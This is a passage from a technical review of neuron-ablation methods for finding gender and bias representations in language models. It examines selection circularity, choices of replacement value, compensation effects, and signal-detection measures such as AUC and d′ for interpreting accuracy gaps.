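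The rule reads the result directly through the output layer, so its score for a neuron in layer 5 of 36 ignores everything the next 31 layers would do. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which provides some support for this shortcut. However, their result concerns what a neuron adds, and later neurons may still amplify or cancel that contribution.

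Kavuri and colleagues also used the method to look for hate speech neurons, but without subtracting a second word list. They removed the top ten neurons and measured the probability that GPT-2 gave to the correct last token of ten hateful sentences. The average log-probability was −12.2. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give −10.8, and the model did worse on all ten sentences. This looks more like general damage, as in Liu and colleagues' comparison without a gap, though Kavuri and colleagues take it as evidence that the neurons represent hate speech. Subtracting the opposite word list makes general damage a less likely explanation for the gender neuron results, but doesn't rule it out.

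### When the selection and the test use the same words

NEAT selects neurons whose removal changes the probabilities of words such as "he" and "she". The test then uses the probabilities of such words to determine the model's answer. The selection therefore nearly guarantees a large effect, so the test cannot independently confirm that the neurons represent gender.

A neuron could have almost the same activation for every text and always raise the score of "he". It would carry no information about the person described, and its Cohen's d would be close to zero. But NEAT would give it a high male score, because the rule never compares a neuron's activation under the male and female concept vectors. Removing the neuron would make "she" more likely for every text, so accuracy would fall on men and rise on women. Kavuri and colleagues saw this effect when they removed male neurons, though removing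 neurons that respond to gender could also produce it.

The method chose its neurons using one artificial input and a shortcut through the output layer, yet they had large effects on real biographies. The result still shows that the rule can find neurons with strong control over gendered words.

Other methods have similar problems. You and colleagues justify their thresholds by the effect on the share of feminine, masculine and neutral words in the output, which is also their main test. Their figures for the chosen thresholds are identical to the main results for Qwen on the same dataset, so they appear to have used the same outputs to justify the thresholds and to test the method. The results also change with the threshold. When the target was feminine sentences, the share of feminine words rose by 0.07 percentage points if neurons had to be active on 8% of tokens, but fell by 0.10 points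 if the requirement was 10%.

Researchers can reduce the circularity by choosing neurons with one set of words, such as "father" and "queen", and testing them with another, such as pronouns. Changing the task is a stronger test. If neurons chosen for their effect on pronouns also matter when the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question about the person's gender, their role cannot be explained simply by their making "he" or "she" more likely. Kavuri and colleagues partly did this with IndiBias, a set of paired stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences about Indian society, but it measures preferences between sentences and has no right answers about gender.

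### Why the methods disagree about layers

In a study by You and colleagues, most gender neurons were near the start of the model, with a sharp peak in the first one to three layers on their larger dataset, InclusiveGender. Martra and colleagues found the strongest signal in the last layer, in all 30 combinations of three models, two languages and five demographic categories. Their models were smaller, with up to about 3 billion parameters. Of the neurons Liu and colleagues found, 55.7% of those in BERT and 36.4% of those in RoBERTa were also in the last of 12 layers.

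Differences between the models may explain part of this, but the scoring rule matters even when the model and the sentences stay the same. You et al. compared their rule with an older, entropy-based rule that selects neurons whose activity is concentrated in one category. The table gives the percentage of selected neurons in each range of layers. Llama has 32 layers and Qwen has 28, numbered from 0.

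| Model and dataset | Rule | 0–5 | 6–15 | 16–25 | 26 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, InclusiveGender | Combined score | 47.3 | 23.1 | 16.8 | 12.8 |
| | Entropy | 35.2 | 31.4 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1, GCGender | Combined score | 41.1 | 5.5 | 11.0 | 42.5 |
| | Entropy | 40.4 | 27.1 | 14.6 | 17.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, InclusiveGender | Combined score | 78.4 | 8.7 | 2.4 | 10.5 |
| | Entropy | 37.8 | 28.6 | 21.3 | 12.3 |
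| Qwen 2.5, GCGender | Combined score | 90.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| | Entropy | 32.4 | 22.8 | 41.9 | 2.8 |

For Qwen on GCGender, the smaller dataset, 2% of the neurons selected by one rule are in layers 16 to 25, compared with 42% of those selected by the other. Even the combined score doesn't always produce the early peak. On GCGender, it selects slightly more neurons from Llama's last six layers than from its first six.

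You et al. argue that their method locates neurons better because the neurons it selects give more precise control. They asked the models to rewrite sentences in a given gender while zeroing the neurons assigned to the other two categories, and counted gendered words. For feminine rewrites by Qwen on InclusiveGender, feminine words rose by 0.17 percentage points as a share of all words, and masculine and neutral words fell slightly. With neurons from the entropy rule, feminine words fell by 4.0 points. Human raters also found the intended gender more often, in 94% to 99% of outputs compared with 85% to 87% without intervention. However, one of the two raters judged that fewer outputs kept the original meaning (86%, down from 93%). Small changes in the intended direction show that removing the other categories' neurons did little harm, but they don't show that the model represents femininity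 in the feminine neurons left in place.

The early peak may have a simpler explanation in the InclusiveGender sentences. Every sentence has exactly one gendered or neutral term, such as "businesswoman", and at least one matching pronoun. A neuron that responds to the word "she" as soon as it enters the model will separate the categories very well. Methods that score neurons by their effect on the output will tend to favour late layers, because neurons there affect the prediction with little or no further processing. Chintam and colleagues found most of their attention heads in late layers and suggest that these heads carry gender information from the profession word to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the pronoun. They also note that Vig and colleagues had found heads in the middle layers using other datasets.

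BiasScore compares activations, as Cohen's d does, but it points to the last layer, possibly because it isn't standardised. If activations are generally larger in late layers, raw differences will be larger there too, whether or not gender matters more. In these models an activation is the product of two terms, so if both are three times larger in one layer than in another, the activation is nine times larger. Martra and colleagues found the peak in the last layer only when they measured this product; when they measured either term alone, it was often in the middle layers. They interpret the multiplication as a filter that concentrates the demographic signal, but larger activations in late layers would produce the same pattern.

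Size can't be the whole explanation, because then every demographic category would have nearly the same top neurons. In the two Llama models, any two categories share only a third to a half of their top 1% of neurons, although this is far more than the 1% expected by chance. Dividing each difference by the neuron's spread would test the explanation. So would computing BiasScore for pairs that differ in an irrelevant word, such as "red" and "blue". If the last layer also dominated for colours, its dominance for demographic categories would mean little.

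Gender also fits the last-layer result least well. It had the weakest average signal in every model, 3 to 11 times weaker than the strongest category. In Llama-3.2-1B, the 50 highest-scoring gender neurons came from 12 of the 16 layers.

### Is a single neuron the right unit?

All these methods assume that the model represents gender in individual neurons. Anthropic argued in an October 2023 article that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

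The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activation across many of them. As a simplified example, suppose a network has two neurons and represents gender as (0.7, 0.7) and past tense as (0.7, −0.7). If a text activates only the gender pattern, zeroing the first neuron leaves (0, 0.7). This removes only half of the gender signal and adds a false tense signal that is as strong as the remaining gender signal, but negative.

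Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this problem by letting researchers remove a learned feature for gender instead of a neuron. However, the features come from a second network, which takes considerable computing power to train and reproduces the original activations only approximately.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation. Cammarata helped find the circuit that introduced the idea, in which an image model appeared to spread a car feature over several dog neurons. On re-examination, no later neuron read that combination. Cammarata also retrained the image model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%.

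Cammarata's evidence for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The audits treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called poles. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures were extensions of one idea. For example, a neuron that began by detecting "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many of the weak activations are included.

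If this is right, choosing neurons is more reasonable than the superposition argument implies, but researchers should examine each neuron's positive and negative poles separately, because zeroing the neuron removes both. If the positive pole makes "he" more likely and the negative pole does something unrelated, the ablation will harm two abilities, and researchers won't be able to tell from a score that ignores the sign of the activation.

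Shone and Dunlap reach a similar view by looking at how a model's output changes when they switch neurons off or move the neurons' outputs to other layers. When many neurons contributed to a fact, those neurons generally represented related concepts. In a second article, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

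Gender may still depend on many neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. But inneratom-ai found that the Gemma 3 models had to keep 21.5% to 37.9% of their neurons on each token to limit the error to the same rise. The evidence that neurons are readable comes mainly from recent models, and Cammarata attributes much of the earlier confusion to older architectures and weaker tools. It is unclear how well this evidence applies to an older model such as GPT-2 large.

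## Removing the neurons: replacement values, numbers and compensation

After ranking the neurons, researchers must decide what value to replace each activation with and how many neurons to remove at once. Either choice can reverse a result. Other parts of the model can also compensate for a removed neuron, so a small change in the answers doesn't always mean the neuron did little.

### Four replacement values

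Zero and mean ablation are the most common methods. Resample ablation gives the neuron the activation it had on another, randomly chosen text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest, on average, to those of the intact model. All four methods remove everything the neuron conveyed about the current text, but their results can still differ greatly.

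Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for biographies of women and 3 for biographies of men. Each unit of activation adds 1 to the score of "she" relative to "he", and the rest of the model contributes a constant −4:

score("she") − score("he") = activation − 4

The difference is +1 for women and −1 for men, so the model gives the right pronoun a probability of 73% in both cases.

| Method | Replacement value | "she", woman's biography | "she", man's biography |
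|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | none | 73% | 27% |
| Zero | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Mean, equal numbers of women and men | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Mean, nine men for every woman | 3.2 | 31% | 31% |
| Resample, equal numbers | 5 or 3 at random | 73% or 27% | 73% or 27% |
| Optimal, equal numbers | 4 | 50% | 50% |

With zero ablation, the model answers "he" for everyone, so accuracy is 0% on women and 100% on men. The neuron distinguished the groups in both directions, but setting it to zero makes it look as if it held information only about women. The rest of the model had adjusted to the neuron always being active, and zero is far below any value the neuron normally takes. For a neuron that is inactive on most texts, zero is an ordinary value and does much less harm.

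Replacing a neuron's activation can remove information, which Li and Janson call deletion, or insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat one text as if it were another. It can also give later layers a combination of activations that never occurred in training, which they may process badly. In Li and Janson's example, a model has two possible inputs, each with a different right answer. If the model loses the information that separates them, it should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If it receives the other input's activation instead, it becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

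They compared ablation methods in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". They ablated each of the model's 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the older methods therefore came from the replacement value rather than the missing information. These components are much larger than single neurons, so the proportions may differ in a neuron experiment.

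Optimal and mean ablation differ when a few activations are extreme. If half of the women's biographies in the example gave an activation of 13 instead of 5, the mean would rise to 6 and "she" would get 88% for every text. The optimal value would be about 4.3, which gives "she" 57%. But researchers have to train the optimal value. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. Li and Janson also acknowledge that an optimised value may make the model use mechanisms it did not previously use for the task.

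### When the mean favours one group

In the table, the mean over nine men for every woman is 3.2, close to the typical value for a man. Putting it into a woman's biography makes the text look partly like a man's. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide a way to measure this. If a text has activation a, a matched text from the other group has activation b, and m is the midpoint between them, a replacement value v amounts to:

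dose = 2(m − v) / (b − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the neutral midpoint, and −1 replaces it with the other group's activation. For a woman's biography in the example, the balanced mean gives a dose of 0, the unbalanced mean gives −0.8, which is most of the way to a full swap, and zero ablation gives −4. For a man's biography, the unbalanced mean gives +0.8 and zero ablation gives +4, so zero ablation pushes men's texts further in their own direction.

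If a share q of the reference set comes from the text's own group, mean ablation gives an average dose of 2q − 1, which is zero only when the set is balanced. Researchers can correct for an unbalanced set by using the midpoint of the two groups' averages. Optimal ablation would not help, because it fits the constant to the same set. With nine men for every woman, the optimal value in the example is 3.22, almost the same as the mean.

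Even a balanced mean can carry information if researchers compute it separately for each position in the text. Li and Janson note that the last position of the longest prompt has only one activation to average, so the "mean" there identifies that prompt. They pooled the later positions to avoid this. The same precaution matters for biographies, which vary much more in length than Li and Janson's prompts.

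### Zero and mean ablation on the same neurons

Veloso and Schütze used both methods on neurons they had selected for stereotypical gender predictions. The table shows the average probability of the expected answer, as a share of three options: the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "they" or "person".

| Model | Ablation | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
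| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 67.66% | 91.49% |
| | Zero, 10 neurons | 63.59% | 90.12% |
| | Mean, 10 neurons | 66.45% | 91.01% |
| | Zero, 50 neurons | 47.03% | 79.86% |
| | Mean, 50 neurons | 61.52% | 88.20% |
| Olmo-7b | None | 63.66% | 90.07% |
| | Mean, 10 neurons | 58.55% | 86.83% |
| | Mean, 50 neurons | 49.77% | 57.53% |

With 50 neurons in Llama, zero ablation lowers the expected stereotyped answer by 20.6 points, and mean ablation lowers it by only 6.1. A reader who saw only the zero-ablation result would think these neurons matter more than three times as much for stereotypes as the mean-ablation result suggests.

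The probabilities of the other two answers explain the difference between the methods. On the stereotyped prompts, zero ablation raised the neutral answer from 3.4% to 29.2% and lowered the opposite gender from 28.9% to 23.8%. Mean ablation raised the neutral answer only to 7.3%. Under both methods, the stereotyped gender's share of the two genders' combined probability fell from 70% to 66%. So the two methods weakened the preference for the stereotyped gender equally, and the extra drop under zero ablation came from a shift away from gendered words. This makes sense if the neurons are usually active before any gendered answer, because mean ablation preserves that shared activity and zero ablation removes it.

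On the factual prompts, zero ablation also impaired the choice between genders more than mean ablation did. Zero ablation lowered the expected gender's share of the two from 93% to 87%, while mean ablation lowered it to 90%.

Mean ablation can also have large effects, however. In Olmo, removing 50 neurons this way lowered the expected answer by 13.9 points on stereotyped prompts and by 32.5 points on factual ones, although Veloso and Schütze had chosen the neurons for stereotypes. In Llama, the stereotyped answers fell more than the factual ones under both methods. A result from one model and one replacement value is therefore weak evidence about what a set of neurons does in general.

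### How many neurons to remove

The Olmo results also show why researchers should report a range of set sizes. With 10 neurons removed, the expected answer fell more on stereotyped prompts (5.1 points) than on factual ones (3.2 points). With 50 removed, the order reversed. Studies that tested only one of these sizes would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the neurons were mainly involved in stereotypes, depending on which size they chose.

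Small sets can miss neurons that matter only in combination, and large sets are more likely to include neurons the model needs for other things. If a concept depends on a few neurons, the effect should rise steeply at first and then level off as the set grows, while unrelated abilities stay intact. A steady rise suggests the concept is spread over many neurons or the damage is general. An effect that changes direction suggests the set mixes neurons with opposite roles, or the measurement is noisy.

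### Fairness Pruning and the religion neurons

The effect changed direction in the experiments by Martra and colleagues. They ranked neurons by BiasScore, using prompt pairs such as one in which either a Christian or a Muslim applies for a job. They zeroed between 1 and 40 of the top neurons and tested the models on BBQ, where a positive bias score means that a model favours stereotyped answers. These are the results for religion:

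| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous score | Same score as a count out of 600 | Disambiguated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 32 | 3.74% |
| | 1 | 5.00% | 30 | 4.76% |
| | 5 | 3.67% | 22 | 4.63% |
| | 40 | 6.67% | 40 | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 36 | 3.84% |
| | 5 | 6.67% | 40 | 4.00% |
| | 20 | 1.50% | 9 | −1.67% |

In the smaller model, removing five neurons lowered the ambiguous score, but removing 40 raised it above its original value. The disambiguated score rose in all three tests. In the larger model, removing five neurons slightly increased both scores, while removing 20 cut the ambiguous score by three quarters and made the disambiguated score negative, meaning the model's answers now tended to go against the stereotype.

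The counts show how few answers lie behind these percentages. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024) reprints BBQ's table of categories, which lists 1,200 religion questions. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, so there are 600 of these. For ambiguous questions, the bias score simplifies to:

score = (stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) / all ambiguous questions

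All seven scores in the table correspond to whole numbers out of 600, which supports the count. The drop from 5.33% to 3.67% is a change from 32 to 22. The model could produce this drop by changing ten answers from the stereotyped person to "unknown", or just five from the stereotyped person to the other person. Many more answers may have changed in ways that cancelled out. The questions also aren't independent, because Parrish and colleagues generated each category from a small number of templates (25 for religion). Each template has about 24 ambiguous questions, so changes within a single template could account for the whole drop.

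The result for 20 neurons in the larger model is stronger. The count fell by 27, which means at least 14 answers changed, and the disambiguated score moved in the same direction. Martra and colleagues call this the most direct evidence that the neurons affect the model's behaviour. But they tested the 3B model's general abilities after removing five religion neurons, not 20, so the result doesn't show whether the effect was specific to bias.

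Martra and colleagues explain the reversals by how they chose the neurons. Because BiasScore ignores the direction of a change, a set can contain neurons with opposite effects. For example, if removing four neurons one after another changed the bias score by −2, +3, +1 and −4 points, the running total would be −2, +1, +2 and −2. The conclusion would depend on how many neurons the researcher removed. A signed score would separate the two kinds of neuron, and Martra and colleagues propose this as the next step.

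The Spanish results show similar swings. Salamandra-2B already leaned against religious stereotypes, with a disambiguated score of −6.94%. Removing five religion neurons moved that score to −11.57%, and removing 40 moved it to −0.46%. Removing neurons chosen for age also changed the religion results. The ambiguous religion score was −9.72% before ablation, −14.81% after removing five age neurons, and −7.87% after removing 20.

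Opposing neurons would produce this pattern, but so would small random disturbances to a model that is often guessing, and the experiments did not remove randomly chosen neurons for comparison. The evidence is stronger that removing so few neurons did little general damage. In the four experiments that Martra and colleagues checked, Llama-3.2-1B's scores on five tests of language, knowledge and reasoning stayed between 97.9% and 101.3% of their original values.

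### When other components make up for the loss

If removing a neuron changes little, later components may have compensated for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another increased its effect on the output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to individual attention heads in several models and to text from across the training data. They described this compensation as imperfect and noisy. It can make an important component look unimportant in an ablation test.

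The name task that Li and Janson used shows the size of the effect. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads help copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the score difference between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing them together with eight backup heads identified in earlier work does 1.9 times as much damage as removing each head alone, added up.

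Removing a backup head alone has no effect if the head does nothing while the main heads work. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and ranked the heads by the increase. They evaluated the ranking by how often it placed a known backup above another head, where chance is 50%. Their method scored 94%, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 40%, so the method was finding backups for the main heads specifically. The same approach could find neurons that take over when researchers remove the top gender neurons.

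Ahmad and colleagues argue that much apparent compensation occurs because later neurons were already cancelling part of the removed neuron's effect, not because they respond to the ablation. Suppose neuron A adds 4 to the score of "she", and a later neuron B reacts to A by subtracting 1, for a combined contribution of 3. When researchers remove A, B stops subtracting, so the score falls by 3 rather than 4. Ablation then understates A's own contribution and makes B look as if it repairs the damage, although B normally reduces A's effect.

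To tell a neuron such as B apart from a backup that switches on, the researchers changed the signal in small steps instead of removing it. A backup should stay inactive until the signal becomes weak enough, while a neuron such as B should change in proportion throughout. They tested four models on judging whether statements were true or false, starting with one or two neurons per model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Of 81 later components, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it.

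Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in GPT-2 small's name task. Seven followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the main signal. This conflicts with the description of the backups as dormant, at least for those heads. However, they studied few tasks and don't rule out components that become active only after an ablation.

Compensation seems a natural explanation for one of the religion results. The top-ranked religion neuron in Llama-3.2-1B had a BiasScore well above the next candidate's. Removing it alone changed the bias scores over all BBQ categories by only +0.12 and −0.07 points and left the model's continuations of five of nine prompts identical. Martra and colleagues conclude that the circuit compensates for losing its main neuron, which they take as a sign that such neurons regulate bias rather than store it.

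But this neuron is in the model's last layer, so no later attention head or neuron receives its output. The other neurons in its block compute their activations without it. Only the final normalisation could change in response to its removal, by rescaling the whole running state. Other neurons may already have been providing the same information, which would make this one redundant without any compensation. It may also have had little influence on the answers, which a high BiasScore doesn't rule out.

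The change was also larger in the religion category than in the averages over all categories. Removing this neuron raised the disambiguated religion score from 3.74% to 4.76%, a slightly larger rise than Martra and colleagues got by removing the top five.

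## Reading the accuracy gap

After the ablation, researchers rerun the test and compare each group's accuracy with its original accuracy. In a concept task, where the model has to name the person's gender, the gap between the groups is the least informative number they get.

### What the gap measures in a concept task

Suppose a model must call every biography either "male" or "female". It answers "male" for a share a of the men and a share b of the women. Then:

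accuracy on men = a

accuracy on women = 1 − b

balanced accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2 = 1/2 + (a − b) / 2

accuracy gap = |a − (1 − b)| = |a + b − 1|

Balanced accuracy depends on a − b, which is how much more often the model answers "male" for men than for women. The gap is |2r − 1|, where r is the average of a and b. In a concept task, the gap therefore measures only how unevenly the model divides its answers between the two words.

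If the answers carry no information about gender, a and b are the same number p, and the formulas give the earlier result, a balanced accuracy of 50% and a gap of |2p − 1|. A model whose answers are unrelated to the biographies therefore has a gap of 0 if it picks "male" half the time, 40 points if it picks "male" 70% of the time, and 100 points if it always picks "male".

### Discrimination and response bias

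Balanced accuracy is a better guide, but it can fall to 50% even when the model still separates the groups perfectly. Each answer depends on a score. In the test by Kavuri and colleagues, the score is effectively log(P(masculine) / P(feminine)), and the answer is "male" if the score is above zero. Suppose every man's biography scores +2 and every woman's scores −2.

| | Men's score | Women's score | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Gap | Balanced accuracy |
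|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | +2 | −2 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Ablation subtracts 5 from every score | −3 | −7 | 0% | 100% | 100 | 50% |
| Ablation gives every biography the same score | −3 | −3 | 0% | 100% | 100 | 50% |

The two ablations produce identical accuracies. After the first, moving the cut-off from zero to −5 would restore every correct answer. No cut-off would help after the second, because the scores no longer depend on gender.

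Signal detection theory distinguishes discrimination from response bias. Discrimination, also called sensitivity, is how well the scores separate the groups, regardless of the cut-off. Response bias is the tendency to give one answer whatever the input. Subtracting 5 from every score creates a strong response bias but leaves discrimination unchanged.

The most direct measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of men called "male" against the share of women called "male" at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen man's biography scores higher than a randomly chosen woman's, with ties counting as half. If three men's biographies score 3, 1 and −1 and three women's score 0, −2 and −3, the man's score is higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 89%. Adding the same constant to every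 score doesn't change the AUC. An AUC of 50% means no separation, and one below 50% means that women's biographies tend to score higher than men's.

For a pilot study in *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a human or an AI. None of them called more than 16% of the AI messages "AI". Yet the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave confidence ratings that separated AI messages from human ones with an AUC of 69% to 90%, depending on the prompt. The smallest, GPT-5.4-mini, had an AUC of only 20% to 34%, which means it usually rated human messages as more like AI than the AI messages. Laubrock points out that a preference for answering "human" can't explain this, because it shifts the cut-off for all messages alike and doesn't change their order.

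Researchers who have only the accuracies can estimate discrimination with a measure called d-prime, written d′. It uses a function z that converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(98%) is about 2. Treating "male" as the positive answer:

d′ = z(share of men called "male") − z(share of women called "male")

For a concept task this is the same as z(accuracy on men) + z(accuracy on women). A companion measure, the criterion c, describes response bias:

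c = −½ × [z(share of men called "male") + z(share of women called "male")]

A positive c means the model is biased against answering "male". A model with 84% accuracy on both groups has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A model with 98% accuracy on men and 50% on women also has a d′ of about 2, but its c is about −1. The second model's balanced accuracy is ten points lower and its accuracy gap is 48 points, but under the assumptions behind d′ it separates men from women about as well as the first. Accuracies of 0% or 100% would make z infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) avoids this with a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

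Language models with almost the same balanced accuracy can have opposite response biases. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, describe two models that had to decide whether a request needed an external tool. Their balanced accuracies were 65% and 64%, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it for most requests, including many that didn't need it.

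Dong and colleagues also changed response bias by intervening inside the models. Adding a fixed vector to one model's activations raised the share of requests for which it called the tool from 37% to 55%. They then trained four models to imitate versions of themselves altered in this way, which moved the criterion with no significant change in discrimination. These interventions add to the model rather than remove neurons, but they show that changing a model's internals can alter how often it gives an answer without altering what it can tell apart.

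### What happened to GPT-2 large

Kavuri and colleagues removed between 1 and 11 of the neurons that NEAT ranked highest for each gender. The table shows some of the steps. They did not report d′, so the last column is calculated from their two accuracies.

| Neurons removed | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Gap (points) | Balanced accuracy | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.37% | 95.08% | 3.28 | 96.72% | 3.8 |
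| 1 male | 69.20% | 98.56% | 29.37 | 83.88% | 2.7 |
| 3 male | 11.85% | 99.09% | 87.24 | 55.47% | 1.2 |
| 11 male | 5.00% | 99.21% | 94.21 | 52.10% | 0.8 |
| 1 female | 97.64% | 13.93% | 83.72 | 55.78% | 0.9 |
| 3 female | 96.15% | 4.31% | 91.84 | 50.23% | 0.1 |
| 11 female | 96.52% | 2.90% | 93.63 | 49.71% | −0.1 |

The effects are very large for so few neurons. Removing a single female neuron lowered accuracy on women by 81 points. Kavuri and colleagues interpret the 94-point gap as strong suppression of what the model represents about men. They interpret the gap after removing the female neurons as confirmation that those neurons represent information about women.

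But by the gap's formula, 94.21 points means only that the model called about 97% of the biographies "female". The balanced accuracies of 52.1% and 49.7% are more informative. They are close to chance, so the final answers barely depended on the person's gender any more, as Kavuri and colleagues' reading predicts.

The other possibility is that the model lost one set of output words, which is plausible given how NEAT selects neurons. Suppose masculine words have a total probability of 30% and feminine words 1% after a man's biography, and the figures are reversed after a woman's. If removing neurons makes masculine words about a hundred times less likely relative to feminine words in every text, the ratio of masculine to feminine falls from 30 to 0.3 for the man and from 0.033 to 0.00033 for the woman. The model now answers "female" for both, but the man's ratio is still 900 times the woman's.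 Kavuri and colleagues come close to this interpretation in an appendix, where they conclude from a related experiment that the neurons connect gender with the pronouns in the dataset, rather than merely storing bias.

The d′ values suggest that the ablation did more than shift every score by the same amount, which should have left d′ near 3.8. Removing the male neurons lowered it to 0.8, and removing the female ones lowered it to about zero. But calculating d′ from one pair of accuracies assumes that both groups' scores form bell curves of the same width, which may be wrong. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) compared the scores that language models gave to their correct and incorrect answers and found unequal spreads, with a ratio between 0.52 and 0.84.

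When the two groups' scores have different spreads, moving the cut-off can make the model appear unable to tell the groups apart. Suppose women's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and men's have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. With the cut-off at 1, accuracy is 84% on both groups and d′ is 2. With the cut-off at −3, the model classifies 99.9% of each group as male, and d′ is 0. The AUC is 91% in both cases because the scores are the same.

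d′ is also less reliable when an accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. After the removal of 11 male neurons, it depends heavily on the 0.79% of women whom the model still classified as "male", which would be one or two people in a sample of 200. If their biographies happen to end with a sentence about a husband, the model may classify them as "male" almost wherever the cut-off lies, and d′ will then be a poor guide to how it classifies the other women.

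A uniform shift can't be the whole explanation for the results in the table. When Kavuri and colleagues removed 11 female neurons, accuracy on men fell from 98.37% to 96.52%. Lowering the scores of feminine words by the same amount for every biography could never turn a "male" answer into a "female" one, so the ablation must have changed some biographies' scores differently from others. This is evidence of some effect beyond response bias, but the drop of less than two points doesn't show how large that effect was.

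The missing measurement is the full distribution of scores for men and for women, before and after the ablation. It needed no extra runs, because Kavuri and colleagues had already calculated the masculine and feminine totals for every biography. An AUC near 50% after the ablation would mean that the output words no longer reflected the person's gender, while an AUC close to its original value would mean that the ablation had mainly made one set of words less likely. A value in between seems quite possible.

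It is also unclear how many biographies the accuracies come from. Kavuri and colleagues describe a random sample of 400, but accuracy on women rose from 99.17% to 99.19% to 99.21% as they removed 7, 9 and then 11 male neurons. In a sample of 400, one changed answer would move that accuracy by 0.25 points if all 400 people were women, and by more if some were men. Steps of 0.02 points would require more than 3,300 women or an average over several samples. The tables give no margins of error, although that matters little for a drop of 93 points.

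GPT-2 large originally preferred the stereotypical sentence in 61.3% of 561 sentence pairs about Indian society from IndiBias. Removing 11 male neurons lowered this to 50.3%, and removing 11 female neurons lowered it to 50.1%. Kavuri and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons capture stereotypes. But as with StereoSet, arbitrary preferences would also bring the figure close to 50%.

### An ablation that mostly changed response bias

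Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, made the measurement missing from NEAT, although for a different concept. They used recordings and transcripts of people describing a picture of a kitchen, and asked models that process speech whether the speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. They then zeroed 0.5% of the neurons in the language part of each model, choosing those active more often for one of the two groups.

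In Kimi-Audio, removing the "healthy" neurons turned 88% of the correct "healthy" answers into "impaired". The AUC fell by only 5.9 points, so the model lost much less of its ability to recognise healthy speakers than a reader would infer from the accuracies alone. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, another model, removing the "impaired" neurons reversed more than half of the correct "impaired" answers when the model had both the recording and the transcript, and the AUC changed by 0.1 points.

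To see how much of the effect was a uniform shift, Zhao and colleagues calculated the change in each recording's score and then:

offset share = (average change)² / average of (change²)

If three recordings' scores change by 1, 2 and 3, the average change is 2 and the average squared change is 4.67, so the offset share is 2² / 4.67, or 86%. If all three changed by 2, it would be 100%. For the four sets of neurons with the largest effects, the share was between 61% and 91%. When Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average shift from the scores, 90% to 97% of the decisions matched those of the intact model.

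A smaller part of the effect varied between recordings. Removing the selected neurons changed the order of the recordings more than removing random ones did, and removing two of the four selected sets also lowered the AUC more. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the neurons mainly control which way the decision goes, while information about impairment is spread widely across the model.

GPT-2 large may have behaved differently. The speech models were much worse at their task, with AUCs of 67% to 84%, so they had less discrimination to lose. Zhao and colleagues also removed far more neurons. For comparison, they used the same method to select neurons for the speaker's gender. Removing these strongly changed the scores for "male" and "female", but not consistently in the direction the neurons' labels predicted. They describe this as a generic drift in the decision. This gives some reason to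 be cautious about calling neurons "male" just because removing them makes a model answer "female".

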